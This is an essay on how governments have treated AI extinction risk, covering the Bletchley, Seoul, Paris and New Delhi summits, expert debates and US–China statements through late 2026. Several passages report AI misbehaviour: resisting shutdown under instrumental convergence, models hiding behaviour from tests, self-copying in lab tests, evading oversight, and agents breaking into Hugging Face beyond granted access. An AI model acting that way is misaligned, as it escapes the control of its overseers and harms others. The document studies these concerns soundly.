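*Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed a smaller group of 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree. Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to acquire resources and resist being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Perhaps the arguments persuade people who study them, or perhaps worried people are more likely to study them. Both surveys predate the AI agents of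 2026, so researchers may answer differently now.

### The case against the premise

Some researchers think governments are right not to accept the warning. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Researchers can improve a method quickly, but companies then have to turn it into products, and people have to adapt their habits, organisations and laws. Factory owners took about 40 years to get much benefit from electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, since hospitals and regulators want evidence first.

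Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. Even a very capable system can do great harm only if it can affect the world, and people decide how much access to give it. In Bostrom's thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole planet into paperclips. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system that misunderstood its instructions so badly would fail at much smaller jobs first, so nobody would put it in charge of anything important. They expect fairly ordinary precautions to keep AI under control, such as audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs.

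If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a treaty to stop the spread of advanced AI could make the world more dangerous. It would concentrate power by leaving the technology in a few hands, and it would make everyone dependent on a few systems that might share the same faults. They would rather make society better at withstanding attacks and accidents, partly because this would help even if they are wrong about the larger danger.

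Scott Alexander and colleagues replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress. They argued that a company could use AI to speed up its own AI research without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it. If so, the slow spread of AI through the economy would give little protection, because the most dangerous systems could appear inside the company that builds them. The expectation that small failures will come first also assumes that people will notice them, which is harder if models can recognise tests and hide what they are doing.

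Later in 2025, people from both camps published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would stop being a normal technology if it could soon do nearly everything people can. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that AI should not control critical systems. Much of their remaining disagreement is about how fast AI will progress. A government can support many precautions without settling that question, but it would probably not give up a decisive advantage over a rival because of a danger it thinks is decades away.

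### Leaders who repeated the warning

Politicians began to quote the 2023 statement within months. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read it to the European Parliament that September. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted it on 26 October in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), a week before he hosted the summit at Bletchley Park.

Sunak said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity might lose control of AI completely through superintelligence. He added that people did not need to worry about this yet and that some experts thought it would never happen. He still thought leaders had a duty to act, because the biggest AI developers were themselves warning of the risk.

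As prime minister, he could accept the extinction risk without giving anything up. The actions he announced were mostly ways of learning more. Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models, and he would propose an expert panel inspired by the one on climate change, which became the panel led by Bengio. He would not "rush to regulate", because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't fully understand. He also promised almost a billion pounds for a supercomputer.

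Sunak also put the books' theory in his own words, saying that countries had no shared understanding of the risks and couldn't hope to work together without one. He was claiming that shared understanding is necessary for cooperation, which is weaker than claiming it is enough.

Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, used the word "existential" more broadly in a speech in London on the summit's first day. She mentioned AI-made bioweapons that could endanger humanity's existence, then asked whether it wasn't also "existential" for an old man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. Two days earlier, President Biden had signed an order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. Its definition of potentially dangerous models included those that could evade human control through deception. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office,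 three weeks before the Paris summit.

### The text signed at Bletchley Park

Before the Bletchley Park summit, Sunak was pressing other countries to label AI as capable of "catastrophic harm" (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*). He succeeded, and the signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, as published by the UK government, accept that the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

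The declaration does not contain the words "extinction" or "superintelligence". A catastrophe could be a pandemic that kills millions or a cyberattack that cuts off a continent's electricity. Governments routinely prepare for such disasters without abandoning the technology involved. A delegate who feared human extinction and one who feared a few severe cyberattacks could both sign the declaration honestly.

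The signatories' promises were also modest. They agreed to identify risks, study them together and develop policies that might differ between countries "based on national circumstances". The UK government, as chair, called the result "a shared consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI". That description is accurate, but the consensus did not extend to the risk of extinction.

The list of signatories is more impressive than the wording. The United States and China both signed, as did Britain, France, India and Israel, which also have nuclear weapons. The other nuclear-armed states, Russia, Pakistan and North Korea, did not. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The European Union repeated the phrase about unintended issues of control in its AI Act of 2024. Its code of practice of July 2025 names loss of control as one of four risks that companies following the code must assess in their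 most advanced models.

China signed the Bletchley Declaration but did not join the smaller group that endorsed cooperation on safety tests on the summit's second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists that group's participants as ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Six months later in Seoul, ministers named a model's ability to evade human oversight as a possible severe risk, which is more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. China attended that meeting too, but did not sign the ministers' statement.

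### What Chinese officials have said

Chinese officials have talked about human control of AI at least as plainly as Western ones. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that people must be able to press the stop button at critical moments. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China launched that October, calls for AI to remain under human control at all times.

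A Chinese standards committee went into more detail in its AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, which warned that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. The 2025 revision refers to loss of control that could threaten human survival. That wording is closer to naming extinction than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, although the committee's guidance carries much less weight than a statement by Xi.

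An American official might reasonably wonder how much the Chinese warnings mean, though the reasons for doubt don't show that they are insincere. A country that is behind in a race has an interest in slowing the leader down whether or not it is afraid. When Gromyko proposed destroying all atomic bombs in 1946, the Soviet Union had none and would have given up very little. China's leaders also promote AI energetically. At a summit of Pacific countries in November 2026, Xi called AI and the digital economy "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged governments to encourage industry to use AI, according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). But American and British leaders have also warned of the dangers of AI while paying for more of it.

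The United States and China came closest to a shared position in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed on a narrow point, that humans and not AI should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the agreement, so each could be fairly sure where the other stood. Neither was likely to want a machine to make that decision anyway, so the agreement was easy to reach and is poor evidence that either would give up something it wanted.

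### Whether incidents moved governments more than arguments

Governments first became interested in extinction risk without a disaster to prompt them. ChatGPT had shown the public what AI could do, researchers had warned of the risk, and the Bletchley Park summit took place within a year of ChatGPT's release. But the interest faded even as the evidence grew, and in February 2025 JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

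In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an August report by the evaluator METR. The attack affected how some company leaders talked. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He cited the attack and AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, the process that Alexander and colleagues had emphasised. Sam Altman agreed that development should slow and said that companies would need their government's help with international coordination, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Both men had already acknowledged the danger by signing the 2023 statement, but the attack seems to have convinced them that it was close enough to justify slowing their own business.

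The attack did not settle the dispute about whether AI is a normal technology. The agents obtained access that nobody had given them, which counts against the view that people decide how much power AI has. But people discovered, investigated and survived the attack, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to learn from such failures.

An incident also tends to focus attention on whatever went wrong. Amodei said he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a catastrophe as the Bletchley Declaration uses the term, but not extinction. A government could respond by improving computer security or prosecuting the company responsible, without asking whether anyone should build superintelligence.

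### Trump from September to November 2026

Trump first responded to the company leaders by denying that the danger existed. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, he posted that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX". He blamed a conspiracy that pleased only China, and wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that he compared the fears to warnings about climate change.

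Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever demanded rules that would bankrupt them. He meant it as a criticism of their business sense, but such a demand is also a reason to believe them, because people seldom invent a danger when doing so would lose them money. This reason isn't conclusive, since a company loses little by asking for regulation until a government agrees, and established companies can sometimes survive rules that would ruin a newcomer.

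On 24 September, hours before he received Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!", according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). China described its position differently. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the meeting. In China's account of the talks, reported in Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026), Xi proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue on AI and work together to prevent its misuse and abuse.

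U.S. and Chinese officials had just held talks on AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls these the countries' first, but Biden's officials had met Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, and the White House added that they would call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. The term could easily mislead, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky use it for a future technology that might kill everyone, while Trump uses it for AI in general, including the systems people already have.

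Trump sounded more cautious in November. He told CBS's *60 Minutes* that the risks were manageable and that he didn't mind guardrails, and he was open to working on them with the Democrats. But he objected to any rules that would leave America far behind China, which he said had none, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). China has in fact required companies to put public chatbots through a government security assessment since 2023, although its rules mostly cover content, not how capable a model may be. If Trump believes that China has no restrictions and wants none, he is unlikely to think that China is afraid of AI.

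On 19 November Trump told leaders at the Pacific summit in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" and anything that would control or stifle the technology, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Days earlier, his administration had moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips in five other countries.

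Reports differ on whether Trump opposed "robust" or "globalist" regulation of AI. Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) uses "globalist". If Anadolu is right, he was mainly rejecting rules made abroad and could still accept American ones. In both versions he also rejected anything that would "control" AI, so the difference may not matter much in practice.

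The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the principle Biden and Xi had accepted for nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control".

Between September and November, Trump went from denying the danger to calling it manageable, while his opposition to strong rules hardly changed. He did not accept in any of these remarks that AI could cause human extinction. It is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face changed his mind, since he called the danger a hoax about two months after it. By the time he spoke of guardrails, he had also met Xi, and his party had lost seats in the midterm elections. He discussed those losses in the same interview,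 according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). AI had also become a political liability for him. Any of these, or some combination, could explain the change in tone.

### The levels reached by February 2025 and December 2026

| Level | By February 2025 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts warn of extinction | Yes, though many disagreed | Yes, with more evidence from tests and incidents, though many still disagreed |
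| A leader repeats the warning | Yes, in Britain and the European Union | Yes, but the American president had called it a hoax |
| Governments sign a text that contains it | No, only one about "catastrophic" harm | No |
| Rivals know that the others mean it | No | No, despite closer contact between Washington and Beijing |

By February 2025 governments had reached the second level, at which leaders repeat the warning, and had signed a milder version of it. The books' theory of cooperation depends on governments believing that their own side could not survive the danger, and the governments that met in Paris had never jointly accepted that. The Bletchley Declaration doesn't commit its signatories to that view, though some people would count it as enough for the third level because it accepts both the potential for catastrophic harm and problems of control.

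Governments were still at the second level in December 2026. The United States and China were talking more, and Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had just called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. But the president of the United States, which had the most advanced AI companies, had publicly rejected the warning, whereas in 2023 the US government had treated a model that could escape human control as something developers should report.

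Leaders may take the danger more seriously than they admit. A president who is afraid has reasons to hide it, since a rival could demand concessions and investors might panic. Public statements are therefore weak evidence of what Trump or Xi believes, but better evidence of what each can know about the other's beliefs. A government that hides its fear might still take precautions at home, but its rivals would have no reason to expect it to hold back.

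## How the summits turned from safety to innovation

The summits were the main place where governments publicly told one another how dangerous they thought AI was, and they said less about the danger at each summit after Bletchley Park. This decline began at the next summit, before Trump returned to office and before France took over as host.

### Seoul

*France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) points out that South Korea dropped "safety" from the name of the second summit, in May 2024, and added innovation and inclusion as core themes. In their declaration, published by the UK government, the leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". Inclusivity mostly meant that poorer countries, and poorer people within countries, should share in AI's benefits.

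Much of the practical work still concerned safety. The leaders in Seoul backed AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models, and attached a separate statement on how these institutes would cooperate on research. But they referred only to a "broad range of risks" and did not mention catastrophic harm or the problems of controlling AI, both of which governments had acknowledged at Bletchley Park six months earlier.

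The ministers who met the next day were bolder. They named a model's ability to evade human oversight and agreed to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risk would be severe. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, according to *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Identifying thresholds was arguably the most useful task any of the summits had set, because uncertainty about a threshold had wrecked cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments.

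### Why France chose "Action"

President Emmanuel Macron put Anne Bouverot in charge of the Paris summit. She has a doctorate in AI, used to run the mobile phone industry's trade association, and had just co-chaired a commission on AI for the French government. India co-chaired the summit, but France chose the themes of its five working groups and the envoys who led them under Bouverot. The groups covered the future of work, trust in AI, public interest AI, innovation and culture, and global governance. More than 700 people took part in them, and a steering committee from some 40 countries and international institutions met five times, according to the French presidency's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*.

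The name was settled by May 2024, when the leaders in Seoul were already looking forward to the "AI Action Summit". Bouverot explained the choice that July on the podcast of the Washington AI Network (2024). She said that "safety" tends to focus attention on risks and keeps people from being "on the front foot", and that after two summits governments had to show they were "not just meeting to meet". She wanted companies to take stock of their existing voluntary commitments rather than make new ones. She also doubted that a discussion of frontier models would mean much to ordinary citizens, and thought they would rather hear how AI might detect cancer or improve schools.

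The working group on trust was responsible for safety. Its plans in the press kit cover cyberattacks, malicious use and the manipulation of information, but not AI that escapes human control. Shortly before the summit, Bouverot told an interviewer that there was "no evidence of that risk today". She added that the Bletchley Park summit had taken place during "a bit of a science fiction moment", when ChatGPT was new. She was describing the mood of 2023, though her critics often quote this remark as if she had applied it to every catastrophic risk. Her claim that there was no evidence is harder to defend, because researchers had already published tests in which models tried to copy themselves to another server. Those tests provide some evidence of the risk, though only weak evidence about what AI will do outside a laboratory.

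French officials had held this view for some time. The commission that Bouverot co-chaired called existential risks hypothetical in its March 2024 report. France also had a commercial interest in a lighter approach. It is home to Mistral, Europe's leading developer of AI models, and both the government and Mistral had lobbied for softer rules in the EU's AI Act. In a commentary published by the Carnegie Endowment, Pouget warned that France would have to convince other countries that it wasn't simply protecting its own companies. He still saw merit in France's case, because regulation built around security could leave AI development in the hands of a few countries, and the rest might accept that in exchange for access.

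### The three weeks before Paris

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that roughly matched the best reasoning model OpenAI then sold. DeepSeek had reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on, although that figure left out earlier research and the purchase of chips. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its stock market value in a day.

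On 21 January Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years. Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI, and that week he issued his own to remove policies he regarded as barriers to American innovation.

Stargate made leadership in AI look enormously valuable, and R1 made it look possible for a country that was behind to take the lead. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race, extra competitors raise the risk of disaster, and R1 suggested that there could be more competitors than people had assumed. In a discussion published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Rob Reich, a political theorist who attended events around the summit, named three causes of the change in Paris, including DeepSeek and France's own ambition. Stargate and R1 can explain the excitement in Paris, but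 not the summit's name or its five themes, which France had chosen months earlier.

### The money

On the eve of the summit, Macron announced that investors would put €109 billion into French data centres and other AI projects over the coming years. The United Arab Emirates and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield promised a large part of it. Macron called it France's equivalent of Stargate. The comparison is fair per person, since France has about a fifth of America's population.

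Ursula von der Leyen then announced a European total of €200 billion. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of it and that the European Commission would add €50 billion. Some of this money may never be spent, and some might have gone into AI without a summit.

France also launched Current AI, a foundation that pays for public-interest AI work, including good datasets, open-source tools and ways to measure AI's effects on society. Ten countries, including Germany, India, Kenya and Nigeria, backed it along with philanthropies and companies such as Google, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*. The foundation began with about $400 million and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. The initial sum was about 0.2% of the European investment pledge.

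Von der Leyen, who had repeated the experts' warning about extinction 17 months earlier, said in Paris that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs" and promised to cut red tape. She didn't take back the warning, and a politician can consistently hold both views, but repeating it had evidently not committed her to restraint. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) reported OpenAI executives as saying that leaders in Paris were privately more interested in data centres than in safety. But leaders who meet OpenAI would probably ask about data centres whatever their views on safety, because OpenAI can build them.

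### The Paris statement

In the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the signatories set out six priorities. They wanted to:

- make AI more accessible, so as to narrow the digital divide;
- ensure that AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- help innovation thrive without letting a few companies dominate the market;
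- encourage uses of AI that are good for workers and for growth;
- make AI environmentally sustainable;
- strengthen international cooperation on governance.

To do this, nine countries launched a platform for public interest AI. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and called for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

The signatories of the Paris statement said little about danger. The word "risk" occurs once, in a promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", such as fake news and fabricated videos. The statement does not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control. The signatories praised the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, and said that they "note" the voluntary commitments made there, which is a weak form of acknowledgement in diplomatic language. They did not mention the thresholds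 on which ministers had hoped to have proposals by then.

These gaps are more simply explained by what France wanted to talk about than by the new American government's influence. The timing doesn't fit American influence, because the final text was identical to a draft dated 30 January that Transformer had already published, according to its article *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. The French drafters may have left out catastrophic risk because they expected American objections, but then it's odd that they kept "inclusive" and "sustainable", words far more likely to annoy the Trump administration.

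The Élysée's list has 58 country entries, but Estonia appears twice, so 57 countries had signed when the statement came out. Climate Action later put the total at 61 countries, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not. The list also includes a few private bodies, such as Hugging Face and a federation of European consumer groups.

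### The case for the wider agenda

The earlier summits were small and rather exclusive. About 100 people attended the one at Bletchley Park, compared with more than 1,000 from over 100 countries in Paris. According to the French press kit, only seven countries took part in all the main international initiatives on AI, and 119 took part in none. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the Paris summit that the power of AI was "in the hands of a few" and asked countries to use the technology to narrow the gap between rich and poor (UN Geneva, 2025). He also called for urgent global guardrails, so he evidently saw no conflict between the two aims.

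A summit about extinction gives a country such as Senegal little to do except listen, because it has no frontier AI company and couldn't stop one in California. It can act on jobs, access to computing power and models that work in local languages. In *Expert Comment*, the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green called the move away from existential threats a "welcome shift" towards human rights, sustainability and the future of work. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp were glad that AI's environmental footprint had at last reached international politics.

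MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, went furthest in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025). He argued that officials had been embarrassed to endorse a science-fiction fear but afraid to dismiss it, so they adopted "AI safety" as a vague phrase covering both extinction and ordinary security problems. In his view, the fear of extinction distracts governments from serious risks that testers can measure, such as disinformation, new kinds of cyberattack, and help for amateurs trying to make biological weapons.

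This defence of Paris would be stronger if the statement had dealt with those risks. It covers disinformation but not biological weapons or cyberattacks. MacCarthy also oversimplifies the earlier summits. He writes that Seoul kept the emphasis on safety to the exclusion of almost everything else, but the leaders there put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety.

People concerned mainly with present harms were not pleased either. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies (2025), in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, that the statement did not adequately address real-world harms. Jessica Galissaire, of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, said that on fundamental rights the signatories had "just committed to talking more". Soon after the summit, the European Commission abandoned a proposed law to help people harmed by AI claim compensation, which suggests that governments had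 not simply turned from distant dangers to immediate ones. Much of the attention that safety lost seems to have gone to investment.

A wider agenda could have served safety too. Before the summit, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, suggested that countries receiving help with AI might promise to follow good safety practices in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a similar bargain. The platform and the foundation launched in Paris could have provided the help, but the summit statement contains no such promise.

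### The critics

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement the company published. He expected AI to amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted governments to make companies disclose how they carry out their safety plans, and to measure the risks from misuse and from AI that acts on its own. But his first request was that democracies stay ahead and keep authoritarian countries from using AI to dominate the world militarily. He criticized governments for neglecting the danger while urging one side to win the race, which would have given a Chinese official little reassurance.

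Bengio had come to Paris with the *International AI Safety Report*, but the organisers gave it a side event while company executives took the main stage. Before the summit he had argued for the precautionary principle, under which governments should act before scientists agree if the possible harm is grave enough. He said he completely supported France's wish to spread the benefits of AI to poorer countries, but objected to what France had left out.

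Russell was blunter, telling Transformer that the draft's failure to address catastrophic risks was "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". MacCarthy quotes him answering the summit's main theme with "You cannot have innovation without safety". That is true of airliners, where passengers and regulators punish a dangerous product quickly, but less obviously true of AI, whose worst failure may come only once, after years of profitable use.

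Tegmark's Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the Paris statement. Tegmark complained that the process begun at Bletchley Park had been "guillotined" and that the statement's empty words were a step backwards. A few months earlier, he had predicted that the United States and China would ensure safety standards for AGI. The Paris statement contained no such standards, and China signed it but the United States did not.

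The critics may have overestimated what a better text could achieve. A stronger statement would still not have been binding, and the Bletchley Declaration hadn't slowed anyone down. The critics' argument about continuity is more convincing, because once the ministers' work on thresholds had dropped off the agenda, someone would have to restart it at a later summit.

CSIS found that safety had almost disappeared from the official documents and moved to fringe events, where researchers and campaigners held lively meetings on loss of control. It had also moved to other parts of government. In Paris, China announced a new body as its counterpart to foreign safety institutes. Days after the summit, Britain renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

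### New Delhi

The next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, helps show whether Paris was an exception. The governments there organised their declaration around seven themes, which the Indian hosts called chakras, including skills, science, energy efficiency and economic growth. The copy published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), contains the word "voluntary" ten times but does not contain "safety" or "risk".

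The closest thing to a warning is in the passage on secure and trusted AI, where the governments wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They recommended industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and suitable policies that enable innovation. The same wording is in the draft circulated nine days earlier in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), so it was not a last-minute compromise. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that companies also made new voluntary commitments in New Delhi, but these concerned how people use AI and how it affects the economy.

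The embassy's list has 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund, and by 24 February the total had reached 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The United States and Britain, which had not signed the Paris text, endorsed this one, as did China. Russia, which had signed neither the Bletchley nor the Paris text, also endorsed it, along with Ukraine, Israel and Iran. The declaration required nothing of its signatories, so governments that agree on little else could endorse it.

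| Statement | Catastrophic harm | Loss of control | Place of safety | Countries at first, besides the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Accepted as possible | "Unintended issues of control" | Main subject | 28 |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | Absent | Absent | One of three goals | 10 |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | "Severe" risks | Evading human oversight | Main practical task | 27 |
| Paris, 2025 | Absent | Absent | One topic among many | 57 |
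| New Delhi, 2026 | Absent | Absent | Only "security" and "trust" | 87 |

The change had therefore lasted a year and gone further. But both later hosts wanted the summits to be about development and investment, and neither was as keen as Britain to discuss extinction. The New Delhi summit also took place five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The 2027 Geneva summit will be the first since that attack.

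### Whether the new framing lowered concern or reflected it

In France, the lack of concern about existential risk preceded the summits' turn to innovation. The commission had called existential risks hypothetical before the Seoul summit, and Bouverot was explaining why she disliked the word "safety" while Biden was still president. The Paris summit did not cause the American change either, since Trump had revoked Biden's order three weeks earlier.

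The European Union and China, two important signatories of the Paris statement, became more specific about the danger after signing a text that ignored it. Five months after the summit, the European Union published its code of practice, which names loss of control as a risk companies must assess. Two months later, a Chinese standards committee referred to a threat to human survival. Officials in Brussels and Beijing had evidently kept working on the problem. If talk of innovation had made their governments less worried, one would expect them to have become vaguer about the danger.

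The summit statements are a poor measure of governments' concern because they depend so much on the host. In 2023, governments accepted the word "catastrophic" in the Bletchley Declaration after Sunak pressed them to. He lost office in July 2024, and no later host pressed them again. Of the 28 countries that originally signed the declaration, 22 are on the Élysée's list for Paris and 26 are on the list for New Delhi. Signing a text about jobs and energy doesn't retract an earlier warning, but it does show that most of these governments were willing to sign a statement without one. The Bletchley text may therefore have made governments look more worried than they were, and some of the apparent decline in concern may not reflect a change in belief.

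A bigger prize can also lead a government to race even if it is as worried about the danger as before. A minister who thought in 2023 that AI was dangerous and that the Americans had already won had little to lose by emphasising the danger. After DeepSeek released R1, the same minister might have thought his own country still had a chance.

The shift from safety to innovation probably did the most harm by making it harder for governments to tell whether others were still worried about AI. The summits were one of the few places where American and Chinese officials could publicly show each other that they were worried. Delegates in Paris or New Delhi who still feared losing control of AI had no summit text in which to say so, and could easily have gone home believing that the others had stopped worrying.

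## Why the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign

The United States and Britain signed the statements at Bletchley Park and Seoul but not the one in Paris. CSIS observed that their absence from the signatories dominated the news. The Paris statement did not mention extinction, and the two countries seem to have had different reasons for not signing it. Their decision therefore does not prove that two of the countries that matter most for frontier AI refused to cooperate against extinction risk.

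### Vance's speech

JD Vance spoke for about 15 minutes on 11 February 2025. He did not mention the statement, according to the full transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), so the speech is evidence of how the administration thought about AI in general.

US Vice President JD Vance began his speech by talking about the opportunities of AI. He said that conferences on new technology tend to be too averse to risk, and that AI called for the opposite attitude. He compared AI to the steam engine and said that too much regulation could prevent a new industrial revolution. The future of AI, he said, would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety".

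Vance's appeal to the benefits of a new industrial revolution is a good reply to someone who would delay a useful technology because of modest risks. But it doesn't address the concern that AI could kill everyone, since no one would be left to benefit. Vance didn't mention extinction, even to argue that it was unlikely.

Vance said that the loudest demands for regulation often come from companies that already lead the market, so politicians should ask whether a safety rule would benefit the public or the company. A politician who accepts this can dismiss the 2023 statement on extinction as lobbying, although not everyone who signed it ran a company. Lawmakers can also write rules that spare small firms. Biden's reporting requirement, for example, applied to developers of the largest models, who were mostly the incumbents Vance had in mind.

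Vance objected most strongly to foreign rules. He said that some governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies and that America "cannot and will not accept that". His examples were two European laws: the Digital Services Act, which covers how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content, and the GDPR, which protects personal data. Neither concerns losing control of AI. He still wanted international rules, but ones that would foster AI instead of strangling it, and he said that America did not want to act alone.

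He then accused authoritarian governments of stealing AI and using it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda. He said the United States would protect its AI and chips from them, and that other countries would regret buying their cheap, subsidised technology. He didn't name China, but his examples, CCTV cameras and 5G equipment, made it clear which country he meant. These warnings were all about what a rival might do with AI it controlled.

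Vance came closest to acknowledging that AI could be dangerous at the end of his speech, when he described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but wonderful tools for liberty in the right ones. He put AI among the things that "could be conceived of as dangerous" and warned that if America and its friends chose to "hold ourselves back", they would endanger the project that Lafayette and the American founders began. He added that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters".

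Comparing AI to a sword works for misuse, since a sword does nothing until somebody picks it up. But the comparison doesn't work for loss of control, because a superintelligence that nobody can control isn't safe in anyone's hands.

### The missing American reason

The United States gave no formal reason for refusing to sign. Reuters reported that the US did not immediately explain its decision, and the Law Gazette, a magazine for English solicitors, reported that it declined to.

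The closest thing to an explanation for the American refusal is in a Times article, *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, which said that the Trump administration had opposed the references to "inclusive and sustainable" AI. This is plausible, because both words were in the statement's title and Trump had spent his first weeks in office closing diversity programmes and taking the United States out of the Paris climate agreement. But Vance used neither word in his speech, and no American official seems to have stated this objection on the record.

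*The Paris AI Summit*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, and other accounts look for the American reason in Vice President Vance's speech at the summit. The speech explains why the Trump administration would have disliked a text like this one, but it doesn't show which sentence was the problem or whether different wording would have changed the decision.

### The British explanation

Britain took a few attempts to give a reason. Downing Street first said that it had not been able to agree "all parts" of the text and would sign only what was in the national interest. It did not say which parts it could not agree, according to OODA Loop's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

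A spokesperson then gave a fuller explanation, reported in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The government agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal well enough with "harder questions" about national security. Five months later a member of the House of Lords asked about the decision, and Twycross (2025), a government minister, replied by letter in almost the same words. She added that Britain still intended to pass a law on AI, which would have to fit "a broader global approach to AI security". She did not identify any passage that Britain had wanted to change or add.

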